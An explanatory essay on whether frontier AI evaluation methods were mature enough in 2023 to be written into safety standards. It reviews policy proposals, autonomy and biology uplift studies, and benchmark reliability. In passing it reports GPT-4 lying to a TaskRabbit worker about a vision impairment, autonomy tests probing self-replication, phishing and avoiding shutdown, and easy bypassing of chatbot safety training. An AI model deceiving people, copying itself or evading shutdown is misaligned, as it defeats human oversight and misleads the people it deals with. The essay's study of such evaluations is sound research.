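# Was frontier AI evaluation science mature enough to codify into standards in 2023?

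## What did the 2023 proposals want to put into standards?

Frontier AI evaluation means testing the most capable general-purpose AI models for abilities that could cause severe harm. It became a public policy issue in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and within four months company executives, academics and policy researchers were proposing that governments base safety rules for such models on the results of these tests. The tests were new, and people disagreed from the start about whether anyone knew enough about them to write them into standards.

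The proposals shared a few terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, which could have dangerous capabilities. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Simply asking a model to do a task rarely shows its best performance, so testers use elicitation: they reword the prompt, give the model tools such as a search engine, or train it further on the task. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough.

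### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A standard is a published document of agreed requirements or methods. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issue standards, and companies normally follow them voluntarily. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) outlines how standards can become mandatory. Companies experiment with different practices, some of these emerge as best practice, standards bodies draw on them, and legislators put the standards into law. These steps often happen in parallel.

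The last step can take two forms. A legislature can state a general requirement and leave the detail to a standard, as the European Union has done for product safety since the 1980s. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that EU product safety regulation relies on standards to define phrases like "sufficiently robust" in technical terms. Alternatively, a government can make compliance with a standard a condition of a licence. A drug company may not sell a drug that has not been properly tested, and under a licensing regime an AI developer could not widely release a model without showing that it had met the standard. In both cases, a sentence that a committee drafted as advice may end up determining whether a product reaches the market, so what it specifies matters a good deal.

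### Four things a standard can fix

One hazard is that a model could help a person with no training in biology make a dangerous virus. A committee that wants to guard against this could write at least four different things into a standard. The details below are invented to show how the four differ.

The committee could standardize the test by requiring every developer to give its model the same 200 questions about laboratory work with viruses. It could also set a limit on the score, so that no developer may release a model that answers more than 60% of them correctly. Alternatively, it could standardize the process and let each developer and its biologists choose the questions. Before release, the developer would have to have qualified biologists examine the model, make a serious effort to elicit its capabilities, and write down in advance which findings would stop the release. It would have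 to repeat the exercise after any large change to the model. Or the committee could standardize only the report, requiring developers to disclose what they tested, how they tested it and what they found, without regulating what they do about the findings.

A test standard names the tests and often the pass mark. A process standard governs how developers organise, document and act on evaluation, and a reporting standard governs what they disclose. A committee can combine these types, but it can't set a meaningful pass mark without a test.

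The three rules require very different amounts of science. To defend the 60% mark, the committee would need evidence that models scoring above it help novices and that models scoring below it do not. The process rule requires much less, only competent evaluators and a credible method, but a developer can comply with it fully and still run a poor test. The reporting rule requires the least science and also provides the least protection, since a developer could disclose an alarming result and release the model anyway.

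### The *Frontier AI Regulation* proposal

Anderljung and colleagues published their white paper in July 2023. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they noted that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by any employer. They focused on models that could have dangerous capabilities, because many of the precautions they wanted apply before anyone knows whether a model has them. In their view, the models then on the market did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety. They suggested training computation as a first rough way to identify models that might, and mentioned an estimate of 10^26 arithmetic operations. They also conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for use in regulation.

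Three difficulties motivated the proposal. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them. Developers cannot reliably prevent people from misusing a model after deployment. Models also spread through open release, imitation or theft, so a mistake may be impossible to reverse. Rules that cover only particular uses of AI, such as in hospitals or power stations, would miss much of this.

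The authors answered with three building blocks for regulation:

- processes for writing safety standards and revising them often, with AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives taking part;
- ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, such as registration, mandatory reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers;
- ways to make developers comply, from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority that can impose penalties, up to licences for deploying frontier models and possibly for developing them.

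They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought that requiring it for the systems of the day could be excessively burdensome.

The building blocks are mechanisms for making and enforcing standards. The paper also proposes four initial standards. First, developers should assess risks thoroughly, using evaluations of a model's dangerous capabilities and of its controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. Second, they should have outside experts scrutinise the model. Third, they should follow standardised protocols that tie deployment to the assessed risk. Fourth, they should keep monitoring the model after release and reassess the risk when they learn something new. The paper suggests a lighter version of the risk assessment at regular intervals, for instance every three months, to catch new ways of enhancing a model already in use.

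Nearly everything in this proposal falls under process, one of the committee's four options. It also includes some reporting, since it calls for outside assessors' results to reach the public or a regulator. It names no test that every model must take. Its protocol for deployment comes closest to a pass mark, sorting models into four levels of risk with an example from biology for each.

| Assessed risk | What the developer should do | Example |
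|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Deploy with no extra restrictions from frontier AI rules | A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology and some high-school ones |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Limit transfers of the model's weights (its trained parameters) to high-risk parties, and monitor closely for a period such as 12 months | An assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature as well as a human but cannot generate novel insights |
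| Some severe risks, some safe uses | Add strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on further training and bans on certain applications | An assistant that can help generate new vaccines and, without safeguards, could predict which pathogens would escape vaccine-induced immunity |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | Do not deploy; secure the model against theft and consider deleting it | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a COVID-level pandemic and order its manufacture by itself |

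The table describes the boundaries between its rows in words and sets no scores for them. A model moves out of the second row when it can do something new in biology rather than summarise others' work. To use the table, an assessor would need a test that distinguishes a model that is very good at reading virology papers from one that can anticipate how a virus might evade a vaccine. Such a test is hard to build, and harder still because the paper also asks for a comparison with what people could already do without the model. If instructions for making a weapon are easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

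Assessors did not have such tests, according to the paper. "We currently lack a robust, comprehensive suite of evaluation methods," it says, and it calls such methods a critical building block for effective regulation. It describes existing practice as largely defining an undesirable behaviour and then using bespoke techniques to see whether a model would produce it. One of these techniques was red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.

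They also list eight properties that evaluations should gain as the field matures. Evaluations should cost less, reveal less proprietary or sensitive data, need less human input and be safe to run. People should settle any difficult trade-offs in an evaluation through a legitimate decision-making process. Evaluations should also be standardised, so that testers can apply them consistently across models, and objective, so that little depends on the evaluator's judgement. Their results should strongly indicate whether a model has the dangerous capability at all.

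Some of these are conveniences, and a regulator could live with an expensive test. But a pass mark means very little unless the test is consistent across models, doesn't depend on the evaluator's judgement, and firmly links score to capability. Otherwise, two teams could run nominally the same test on the same model and reach opposite verdicts. The paper refers to the "art" of eliciting capabilities from new models and calls for outside testers experienced enough to exercise calibrated judgement. That is a sensible requirement, but it implies that results in 2023 depended heavily on who ran the test.

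### Altman's tests to pass

Two months earlier, on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made more definite proposals to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee (official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). When Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three reforms in plain English, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He then proposed safety standards built on dangerous capability evaluations, which he described as "specific tests that a model has to pass" before deployment. His example was whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild". Finally, he proposed that independent auditors check models against safety thresholds and "percentages of performance on question X or Y".

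Altman describes a standard with tests to pass and percentages to reach, backed by a licence. Anderljung and colleagues also discuss licensing, but they speak of risk assessments informed by evaluations. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, so people close to the same company were describing quite different kinds of standard within weeks of each other.

It would be unfair to read too much into a quick answer to a senator who had asked for specifics. Silicon Republic's *What you need to know about the Sam Altman hearing* reports that Altman also suggested the government regularly update its safety standards and evaluation requirements with input from a broad range of experts, which is much closer to the white paper. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for more powerful future systems, not for the capabilities models had at the time.

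Altman was also less sure about where the licensing line should fall. In Hendrix's (2023) rush transcript, *Transcript*, Senator Jon Ossoff asked him to define what a law would cover. Altman replied that a threshold based on training computation would be easiest, but that he would prefer one based on capability, which was "harder to do" but more accurate. When Ossoff asked which capabilities, Altman first offered to follow up with the senator's office. Pressed, he named the ability to manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. Neither description is yet a test, since a legislator would still have had to ask how much help counts, to whom, and how to measure it.

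Even his chosen example was at an early stage. Altman (2023) writes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, to evaluate the model's ability to carry out certain autonomous actions. He calls this evaluation "preliminary". He also writes that OpenAI could not anticipate every potential abuse or failure of its technology before deployment.

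The other two witnesses wanted different things. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, asked for a review like the US Food and Drug Administration's, in which a developer would have to argue that the benefits outweigh the harms and qualified outsiders would judge the argument. This kind of review does not require a fixed test. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Altman's position later softened. Fortune (2025) reports that by May 2025 he was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

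### What 51 experts agreed on

Supporters of evaluation could point to an apparent consensus. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on what laboratories should do if they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 people and 51 replied, about half of them from such laboratories. Of the respondents, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that laboratories should run dangerous capability evaluations, and nobody disagreed. The average score was 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2.

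The figure is evidence that the people closest to the field wanted testing, but it is almost no evidence that the tests were ready for a standard, because the survey didn't cover that. Respondents were asked whether they agreed that AGI laboratories "should run evaluations to assess their models' dangerous capabilities". The statement gave misuse potential, manipulation and power-seeking as examples, but included no specific test or pass mark. Someone who thought the existing tests were nearly worthless could still strongly agree, and might do so because running more of them would help improve them.

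Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had raised the level of agreement, and they described the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice as still very much up for debate. The survey did not specify a date, so some respondents may have been thinking of the present and others of a time closer to AGI. Respondents broadly supported pausing development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities were found (an average of 1.6), but the paper still listed exactly what a laboratory should do in that case as an open question.

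The survey team also held a workshop with 21 of the invited experts on 5 May and asked what was blocking the creation of best practices. One answer was a lack of appropriate evaluation criteria, including for dangerous capability evaluations. So some members of the very small community that supported the tests almost unanimously also said that they lacked good criteria for them. At least seven of the survey's respondents and two members of the survey team later co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which cites the 98% figure, so the two documents are not independent evidence.

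Nearly everyone in this circle wanted the tests but few thought they were finished, and the dispute that followed was about what to do with them. Critics, and some of the proposers, held that the tests were too new, too unreliable and too quickly outdated to write into a standard. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that premature government action could lead to ossification. Others replied that a standard need not name any tests. It could require developers to evaluate their models, let outsiders check the work and act on the results, while the methods kept improving. The critics answered that a duty to act on a test result protects the public only if the result is roughly right.

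## Which dangerous capability tests existed in 2023, and what did they find?

A committee drafting a standard in mid-2023 would have had few tests to choose from. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine kinds of dangerous capability that developers should look for, including cyberattack, weapons acquisition, manipulation and self-replication. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and several universities and institutes, so they were well placed to know what was under way, but they could point to only a handful of early efforts. ARC had tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude could replicate by themselves. OpenAI and outside experts had tested GPT-4's skill at cyberattacks and at buying certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was working on a manipulation test, a game in which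 the model must get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

The paper is a research agenda and reports no test results of its own, but it describes what good tests would look like. They should cover a wide range of difficulty, so that testers can see a model approaching a danger point. Testers should combine red teaming with careful elicitation. Eventually, they would also need tests that could rule out the possibility that a model is behaving well only to pass.

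Shevlane and colleagues described several limits of these evaluations. The harm a model does depends partly on the world around it, which no test of the model can capture, and nobody can foresee every route to a catastrophe. Testers can also miss an ability because they don't yet know how to bring it out. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so tests on small ones may give no warning. There were too few outside evaluators, and people might trust a good result too much. Shevlane and colleagues still recommended that policymakers require outside audits of highly capable models and build these evaluations into the regulation of deployment.

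### Autonomy: could GPT-4 survive by itself?

The best-known test of 2023 was the one Altman described to the Senate as preliminary. OpenAI gave ARC early versions of GPT-4 before release, and the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes how ARC tested them.

A language model only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran the code the model wrote and let it reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack (tricking a particular person into handing over something like a password), installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people online for small jobs. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective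 at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

The system card doesn't give scores or the number of attempts. According to the card, ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks) and never had access to the version that OpenAI released. The released model could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that weakness in both areas had limited the earlier versions. The public therefore had a reassuring result only about a somewhat weaker model. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

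In a famous episode from the test, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, a fuller account published later, shows that the model acted less autonomously than this suggests. Its starting instructions included the plan to hire a person, login details and a false name. A researcher operated the browser by hand on the model's commands and was "fairly forgiving" when they were ambiguous. When the model decided to pass a CAPTCHA to a copy of itself, the researcher replaced its reasoning with a hint to ask the worker again. The model did produce the excuse about its eyesight without such help. But the CAPTCHA had timed out by the time the model returned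 with an answer, and the researcher stopped there.

ARC Evals said it allowed this help so it could explore abilities just beyond the model's reach. That is sensible for exploration, but it would be a poor basis for a pass mark, because the score would partly reflect the researcher's help.

### The December 2023 task suite

By December the team had become a separate organisation called METR and had tightened its method. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tried to measure what they called autonomous replication and adaptation. An AI system has this capability to the extent that it can make money, use it to obtain computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. They left out the ability to escape a developer's control because they wanted the threshold to be useful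 even if someone had already stolen or leaked the model.

The team built four agents, meaning language models connected to software that lets them act. Three used versions of GPT-4 and one used Claude. Each agent attempted the same 12 tasks once, for a total of 48 runs. For each task, the team specified what to tell the model, how to set up the computer, when a human overseer should step in, and what counted as complete or partly complete. Overseers no longer helped an agent that was stuck. They mainly simulated actions that could affect real people, worked around faults in the tools, and overrode refusals. If a model wrote that it could not do the task, an overseer replaced that sentence with one announcing a plan. In one phishing run this happened ten times, about 6% of the agent's actions.

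The published results list nine of the 48 runs as completed and three as partly completed. All four agents found a password in a set of files. Some also made a phone call through an online service, looked up an election figure on Wikipedia or listed the most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks. In the phishing run with the refusals, which lasted more than a hundred actions, the agent researched someone else with the target's name, built an unconvincing copy of a university login page and got stuck in a loop while trying to put it online. Other agents invented email addresses or shut down their own program.

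Kinniment and colleagues chose 12 tasks that they believed were all easier than surviving in the wild. An agent that fails most of them despite good elicitation is probably far from that ability, so a low score is good evidence of safety. An agent that passed all 12 might still be unable to replicate, so a high score mostly shows that the team needs harder tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from the threshold. They thought it highly unlikely that casual users of those versions of GPT-4 or Claude could come close without fine-tuning. But they wrote that better software around the model, further training or a larger model could each change the result, and that the evaluations were "not adequate to rule out" near-future agents with the capability. They had seen a hint of this in their own data, where the released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the early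 version, although OpenAI had fine-tuned it for helpfulness and harmlessness, not for anything resembling these tasks.

### Expert red teaming, and an audit that needed help

Most of the other evidence in 2023 came from specialists probing a model. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. On cybersecurity, they found that the model could explain some vulnerabilities if the code was short enough, but did poorly at building attacks that exploited them. It could also draft realistic phishing messages when given background on the target.

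The weapons specialists ran something closer to an experiment, putting a set of questions to both GPT-4 and traditional search engines. They found that GPT-4 reduced research time, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. The comparison makes this finding useful, but OpenAI did not state how many people or questions were involved, or how often GPT-4 saved no time. It also reported that many answers were too vague to use or contained errors that would set an attacker back. OpenAI said the exercise was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

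Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (October 2023) gives the more candid account of how such work went. Anthropic had piloted "frontier threats red teaming", in which specialists define the most important threats and then probe the model at length for signs that it could make them worse. The team then tries to turn what it learns into tests that others can repeat, though this step was still largely an aspiration. Anthropic described red teaming as "presently more art than science" and said that nobody had standardised the process.

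National security testing had practical problems too. Some of it needed testers with security clearances, who might then be unable to tell the developer what they had found, making weaknesses harder to fix. It was also unclear what would happen legally if a model output information controlled by law.

Anthropic had also let ARC audit its models for dangerous capabilities such as accumulating resources and self-copying. This was harder than Anthropic had expected. ARC needed substantial scientific and engineering support, and providing it full-time took staff away from Anthropic's own evaluations. More seriously, Anthropic realised when it read the final report that it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the method. Auditors normally limit what they tell the company under audit, to protect the integrity of the result, but AI companies had most of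 the expertise in getting a model to perform near its limits.

This admission carries some weight because Anthropic made it against its immediate interest, when it could have looked safe by accepting the audit and keeping quiet. It also shows a problem for any standard that relies on outside testers. An auditor that has little contact with the developer may fail to draw out the model's full capabilities and report a falsely low result, but working closely with the developer lets it learn what the test contains and help run it. Anthropic wanted more collaboration, which would probably have made the measurement more accurate but less independent.

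### Biology: did a chatbot add anything to the internet?

Much of the alarm about misuse concerned biology, where the evidence depended on whether researchers had run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (June 2023) called it an open question whether language models taught people about hazardous topics better than search engines did. To answer that, a study has to include people using a search engine.

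That same month, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reported an exercise from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two larger studies followed in January 2024, too late to inform standards drafted in 2023. The research organisation RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), and OpenAI published a study by Patwardhan and colleagues.

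| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | Three groups of three or four non-scientists, for one hour | None | Chatbots supplied information that the researchers found alarming |
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams of three | Internet alone against internet plus a language model | No measurable difference in the quality of attack plans |
| OpenAI | About 100 people | Internet alone against internet plus GPT-4 | At most a mild improvement, not statistically significant |

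The classroom exercise had the weakest design but led to the most dramatic claim. According to the paper's abstract, language models will make pandemic-class agents "widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". The student groups asked several chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and received names of pathogens and pointers to published methods and suppliers. But the students could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is hard to know what the chatbots contributed. They had also heard experts discuss biological risk earlier in the course, which would have helped them know what to ask.

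Soice and colleagues called their work a qualitative classroom exercise and "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", with no standard prompts or detailed records. They also conceded that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. The exercise gave reasonable grounds for more research. It showed that the models' safety training was easy to get around, and one group met no refusals, but it couldn't show that a chatbot increased anyone's ability to do harm.

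RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) supplied the missing comparison between planning an attack with a language model and planning one with the internet alone. Teams of experts played malicious groups and planned a hypothetical attack, some using only the internet and others using a language model as well. Judges then scored how workable each plan was. AI CERTs reports that plans made with a model averaged 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale, with a p-value of 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. RAND concluded that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

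This is much better evidence than the classroom exercise, though a study with 15 teams could easily miss a moderate effect. The forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* points out, as Mouton and colleagues did, that the method is sensitive to who takes part. According to AI CERTs' summary, for example, the highest-scoring plan came from a team that specialised in jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training). One team's result proves little, but a larger study would need to follow it up. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about RAND's work and another recent experiment, argued that people should treat such reports as guides to future research rather than as definitive findings.

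OpenAI's study had more participants, but like the other two, it measured only what people could find out or write down. A person who can write a good plan for an experiment may still fail to carry it out, because laboratory work depends heavily on practised manual skill and on noticing when something looks wrong.

### What a controlled laboratory trial required

Nobody tested that gap on a large scale until the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five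 laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. They received only safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models.

The main outcome, fixed before the trial began, was success in all three core tasks. In the language-model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) achieved this, against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some results suggested that the models helped with parts of the work. On growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, which fell just short of significance, and people with a model tended to get further through the steps of each task. After seeing how few people succeeded, the team added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that the success rate with a model was about 1.4 times the rate without one, but the plausible range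 was 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes no benefit.

Much of the work went into preventing false conclusions. The staff who assessed samples did not know which group had produced them. Two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples, and the staff mixed those from both groups before testing. The researchers registered their analysis plan before learning who had been in which group. They also needed an ethics board's approval, a secure laboratory and paid participants, who attended 37 four-hour sessions on average. The study took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, compared with at most 12 hours for the classroom exercise.

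Even this trial was too small, because far fewer participants succeeded than the team, experts and skilled forecasters had expected. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one, but with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them were changing quickly, and extra tools built around a model could increase its effect. The participants may not have got the best out of the models, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

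*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used a different design and got a very different result in the same month. It reports that language models substantially improved novices' performance on biology tasks done at a computer, often to expert level or above. Both findings can be true, since one concerns computer work and the other concerns work with cells and liquids. But a committee setting a limit on "help to novices" would have to decide which kind of work it meant, and the choice could determine whether a model passed.

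### Which tests could an outsider have repeated?

Shevlane and colleagues had warned that making tests repeatable would create risks. Publishing test questions lets others train models on them, either to cheat or to build the dangerous capability. Publishing the best ways to draw out a capability may help people misuse it. Some secrecy was therefore deliberate and defensible, but testers still need a written method to follow.

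ARC's early test of GPT-4 was not repeatable. The system card lists some of the tasks but gives no scoring rules, and the public never had access to the versions that ARC tested. Expert red teaming wasn't repeatable either, since by Anthropic's account it had no standard process. Another university could have run a class like the one that Soice and colleagues described, with the same group sizes and time limit, but could not have replicated the original without its prompts or records.

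The studies with comparison groups used designs that others could copy. A second organisation could recruit teams, give half of them a language model and have judges score the plans, although different experts might well produce a different result. Hong and colleagues specified their protocol most fully, with numerical success criteria for each task, but it did not exist until 2025 and required a laboratory and months of work.

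At the end of 2023, METR's suite of 12 tasks was the closest thing to a written protocol that a standards committee could use. Kinniment and colleagues published full specifications for the tasks and transcripts of the runs. They also set the models to give their most likely answer at each step, which makes an agent's behaviour easier to reproduce. But they did not publish the agents' code, so an outsider would have had to write new software to connect the model to its tools. In METR's experience, the quality of that software significantly affected what the agents could do.

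## How far could a test result of 2023 be trusted?

Being able to repeat a test exactly does not settle how far to trust its result. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (January 2024) argues that the tests of the day could not yet withstand the scrutiny of a court case. Apollo, which itself evaluates AI models, published the essay because it expected future laws to tie consequences to particular test results, and a company that lost money over such a result might challenge it in court.

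In an essay, Apollo Research divides the development of a technical field into three stages and compares each to a period in aviation. In a nascent field, researchers try different procedures and agree on very little, as in the early 20th century, when aviation pioneers were mainly trying to get planes to fly reliably. In a maturing field, companies, academics, auditors and policymakers agree informally on good practice, as they did in aviation between about 1920 and 1950. A mature field has formal standards, statistical estimates of confidence and widely accepted techniques, and everyone knows what follows from a given result. Apollo Research calls such a field "ready for law" and places aviation there from about 1960. It describes the testing of language models for dangerous capabilities as still very young.

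The United States passed its Air Commerce Act in 1926, more than thirty years before the date the essay gives for aviation being ready for law. "Ready for law" must therefore mean only ready for laws that attach fixed consequences to specific test results.

The essay lists questions that a mature field should be able to answer about any of its tests:

- What precisely does the test measure?
- How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover?
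- Do the results hold under different conditions?
- Do reruns give the same result?
- Does the test support a statistical guarantee, such as a bad outcome being less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use?
- How accurately do results on current systems predict what future systems will do?

The tests of 2023 did poorly on all six, although some of the evidence for this was weaker than it looked at the time.

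### What did a score measure, and how much did it cover?

The clearest example of a misleading score came from Anthropic, which ran its models on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Some of the models got a bias score of 0, which means no bias on a scale from −1 to 1. The team was optimistic until a colleague who had helped create BBQ asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out that they were not. One of the company's best engineers had spent a full week implementing the test, yet the team noticed the mistake only because that colleague happened to work there. A regulator who received the same score in a report would probably have accepted it.

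Tests for dangerous capabilities can cause the same confusion, because a model that refuses to write a phishing message can get the same zero as a model that can't write one. METR's overseers dealt with this in December 2023 by overriding refusals. The problem still arose in 2026, when, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions and had an older model answer any it refused. The score was 93.18% with the older model's help and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a regulator worried that someone might steal the model and train the refusals out of it would need a different figure.

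A test can also measure the wrong ability. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* discusses a multiple-choice benchmark built to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information, and not optimised for measuring practical laboratory knowledge. A high score on it shows that a model can recall relevant facts, but not that it can help a novice whose cell cultures keep dying.

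Tests also covered little of what a model might be asked to do. Apollo Research gives the example of a test that words a question only one way, which samples almost nothing of what users might type. METR's suite had 12 tasks, and each agent tried each task once. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023, found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* concludes that a low score in one area is not enough to judge how much help the model would give in another.

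Few tests of any kind looked at people using a model. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which less than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 took account of interaction between people and the system. The count includes many evaluations with no connection to severe harm. But misuse usually involves a person who asks, gets stuck and asks again over days or weeks, and the evaluations that ignored interaction left this out.

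### How much could formatting change a score?

The most quoted evidence against the tests of 2023 is that a model's score can depend on how the questions are formatted. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied only the capital letters, the spacing, the symbol between a label and its text, and the numbering of the options. The instructions kept their meaning, and the worked examples in the prompt stayed the same. On one task, the accuracy of the open model LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats.

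That figure is an extreme. With ten randomly chosen formats for each task, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, a commercial OpenAI model, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. Anthropic also found that on MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, writing the options as (1) instead of (A), or adding a space before the answer, could change accuracy by about 5%.

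A 7.5-point gap is enough to change whether a model passes. If a committee forbade the release of any model scoring above 60%, the same model could score 57% in one layout and 64% in another, and its developer could choose the layout after seeing both scores.

Ordinary significance tests account for chance in which questions the researcher picks, but not for the choice of format. Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of models and counted how often one model led by at least two points in one format and trailed by at least two in another. For the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, this happened about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so two researchers who had each used only one of the formats would have reported opposite findings with equal confidence.

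Two years later, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argued that much of this sensitivity came from crude marking. Many benchmarks score a model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the permitted answers, or by searching its reply for an exact string, so a correct answer in unexpected words counts as wrong. The team tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and had another language model judge whether each reply matched the correct answer in meaning. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Agreement between templates on the ranking of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement.

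This seriously challenges the 2023 findings, because Sclar and colleagues had mostly scored answers by comparing probabilities. But it doesn't fully refute them, since the later study used newer models, all trained to follow instructions. Its human check also found more variation than the averages suggest. People marked replies to a sample of questions under all 12 templates, and the verdict was the same every time for only 73% of the questions, and for 52% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Gains and losses cancel out in an average, so a model's overall score can be steady while its answers to particular questions change between right and wrong. This variation matters for misuse, because someone trying to misuse a model needs only one of the 12 wordings to work.

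A regulator in 2023 could not rely on a reported score if either the model or the marking was at fault. But a marking fault could be fixed sooner, because marking is much easier to improve than a model.

The formatting results apply less directly to the dangerous-capability tests of 2023, because few of those were multiple-choice exams. A biologist testing a model can rephrase a question that gets a poor answer, and an agent gets many chances to correct itself. The uncertainty in these tests came mostly from the software around the model and the skill of the testers.

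### Did two laboratories get the same answer?

Anthropic reported that AI companies did not run MMLU consistently, although the test should be easy to standardise because each of its fixed questions has one correct answer. Some companies used techniques known to raise scores, such as showing the model worked examples or having it reason step by step. Anthropic also found questions with wrong answers marked as correct.

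Apollo Research describes how prompting techniques affected the contest for the top MMLU score in late 2023. Google announced that its new model, Gemini Ultra, had beaten GPT-4 using a new way of combining the model's answers. With a simpler method, in which each model answered 32 times and its most common answer was counted, GPT-4 was still ahead. A few days later, Microsoft announced another prompting technique and narrowly took the record. Comparing the models' capabilities therefore required specifying which technique was used.

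Requiring everyone to use the same procedure doesn't fully solve this. Stanford's HELM, a project that runs a common set of tests on many models, prompted all of them in the same way. But Anthropic had trained Claude on a particular dialogue format and found that the model sometimes answered oddly without it, so the company thought HELM gave a misleading impression of Claude. If a standards committee fixes the prompt, some models will perform below their ability, but if it lets developers choose the prompt, the scores are no longer comparable.

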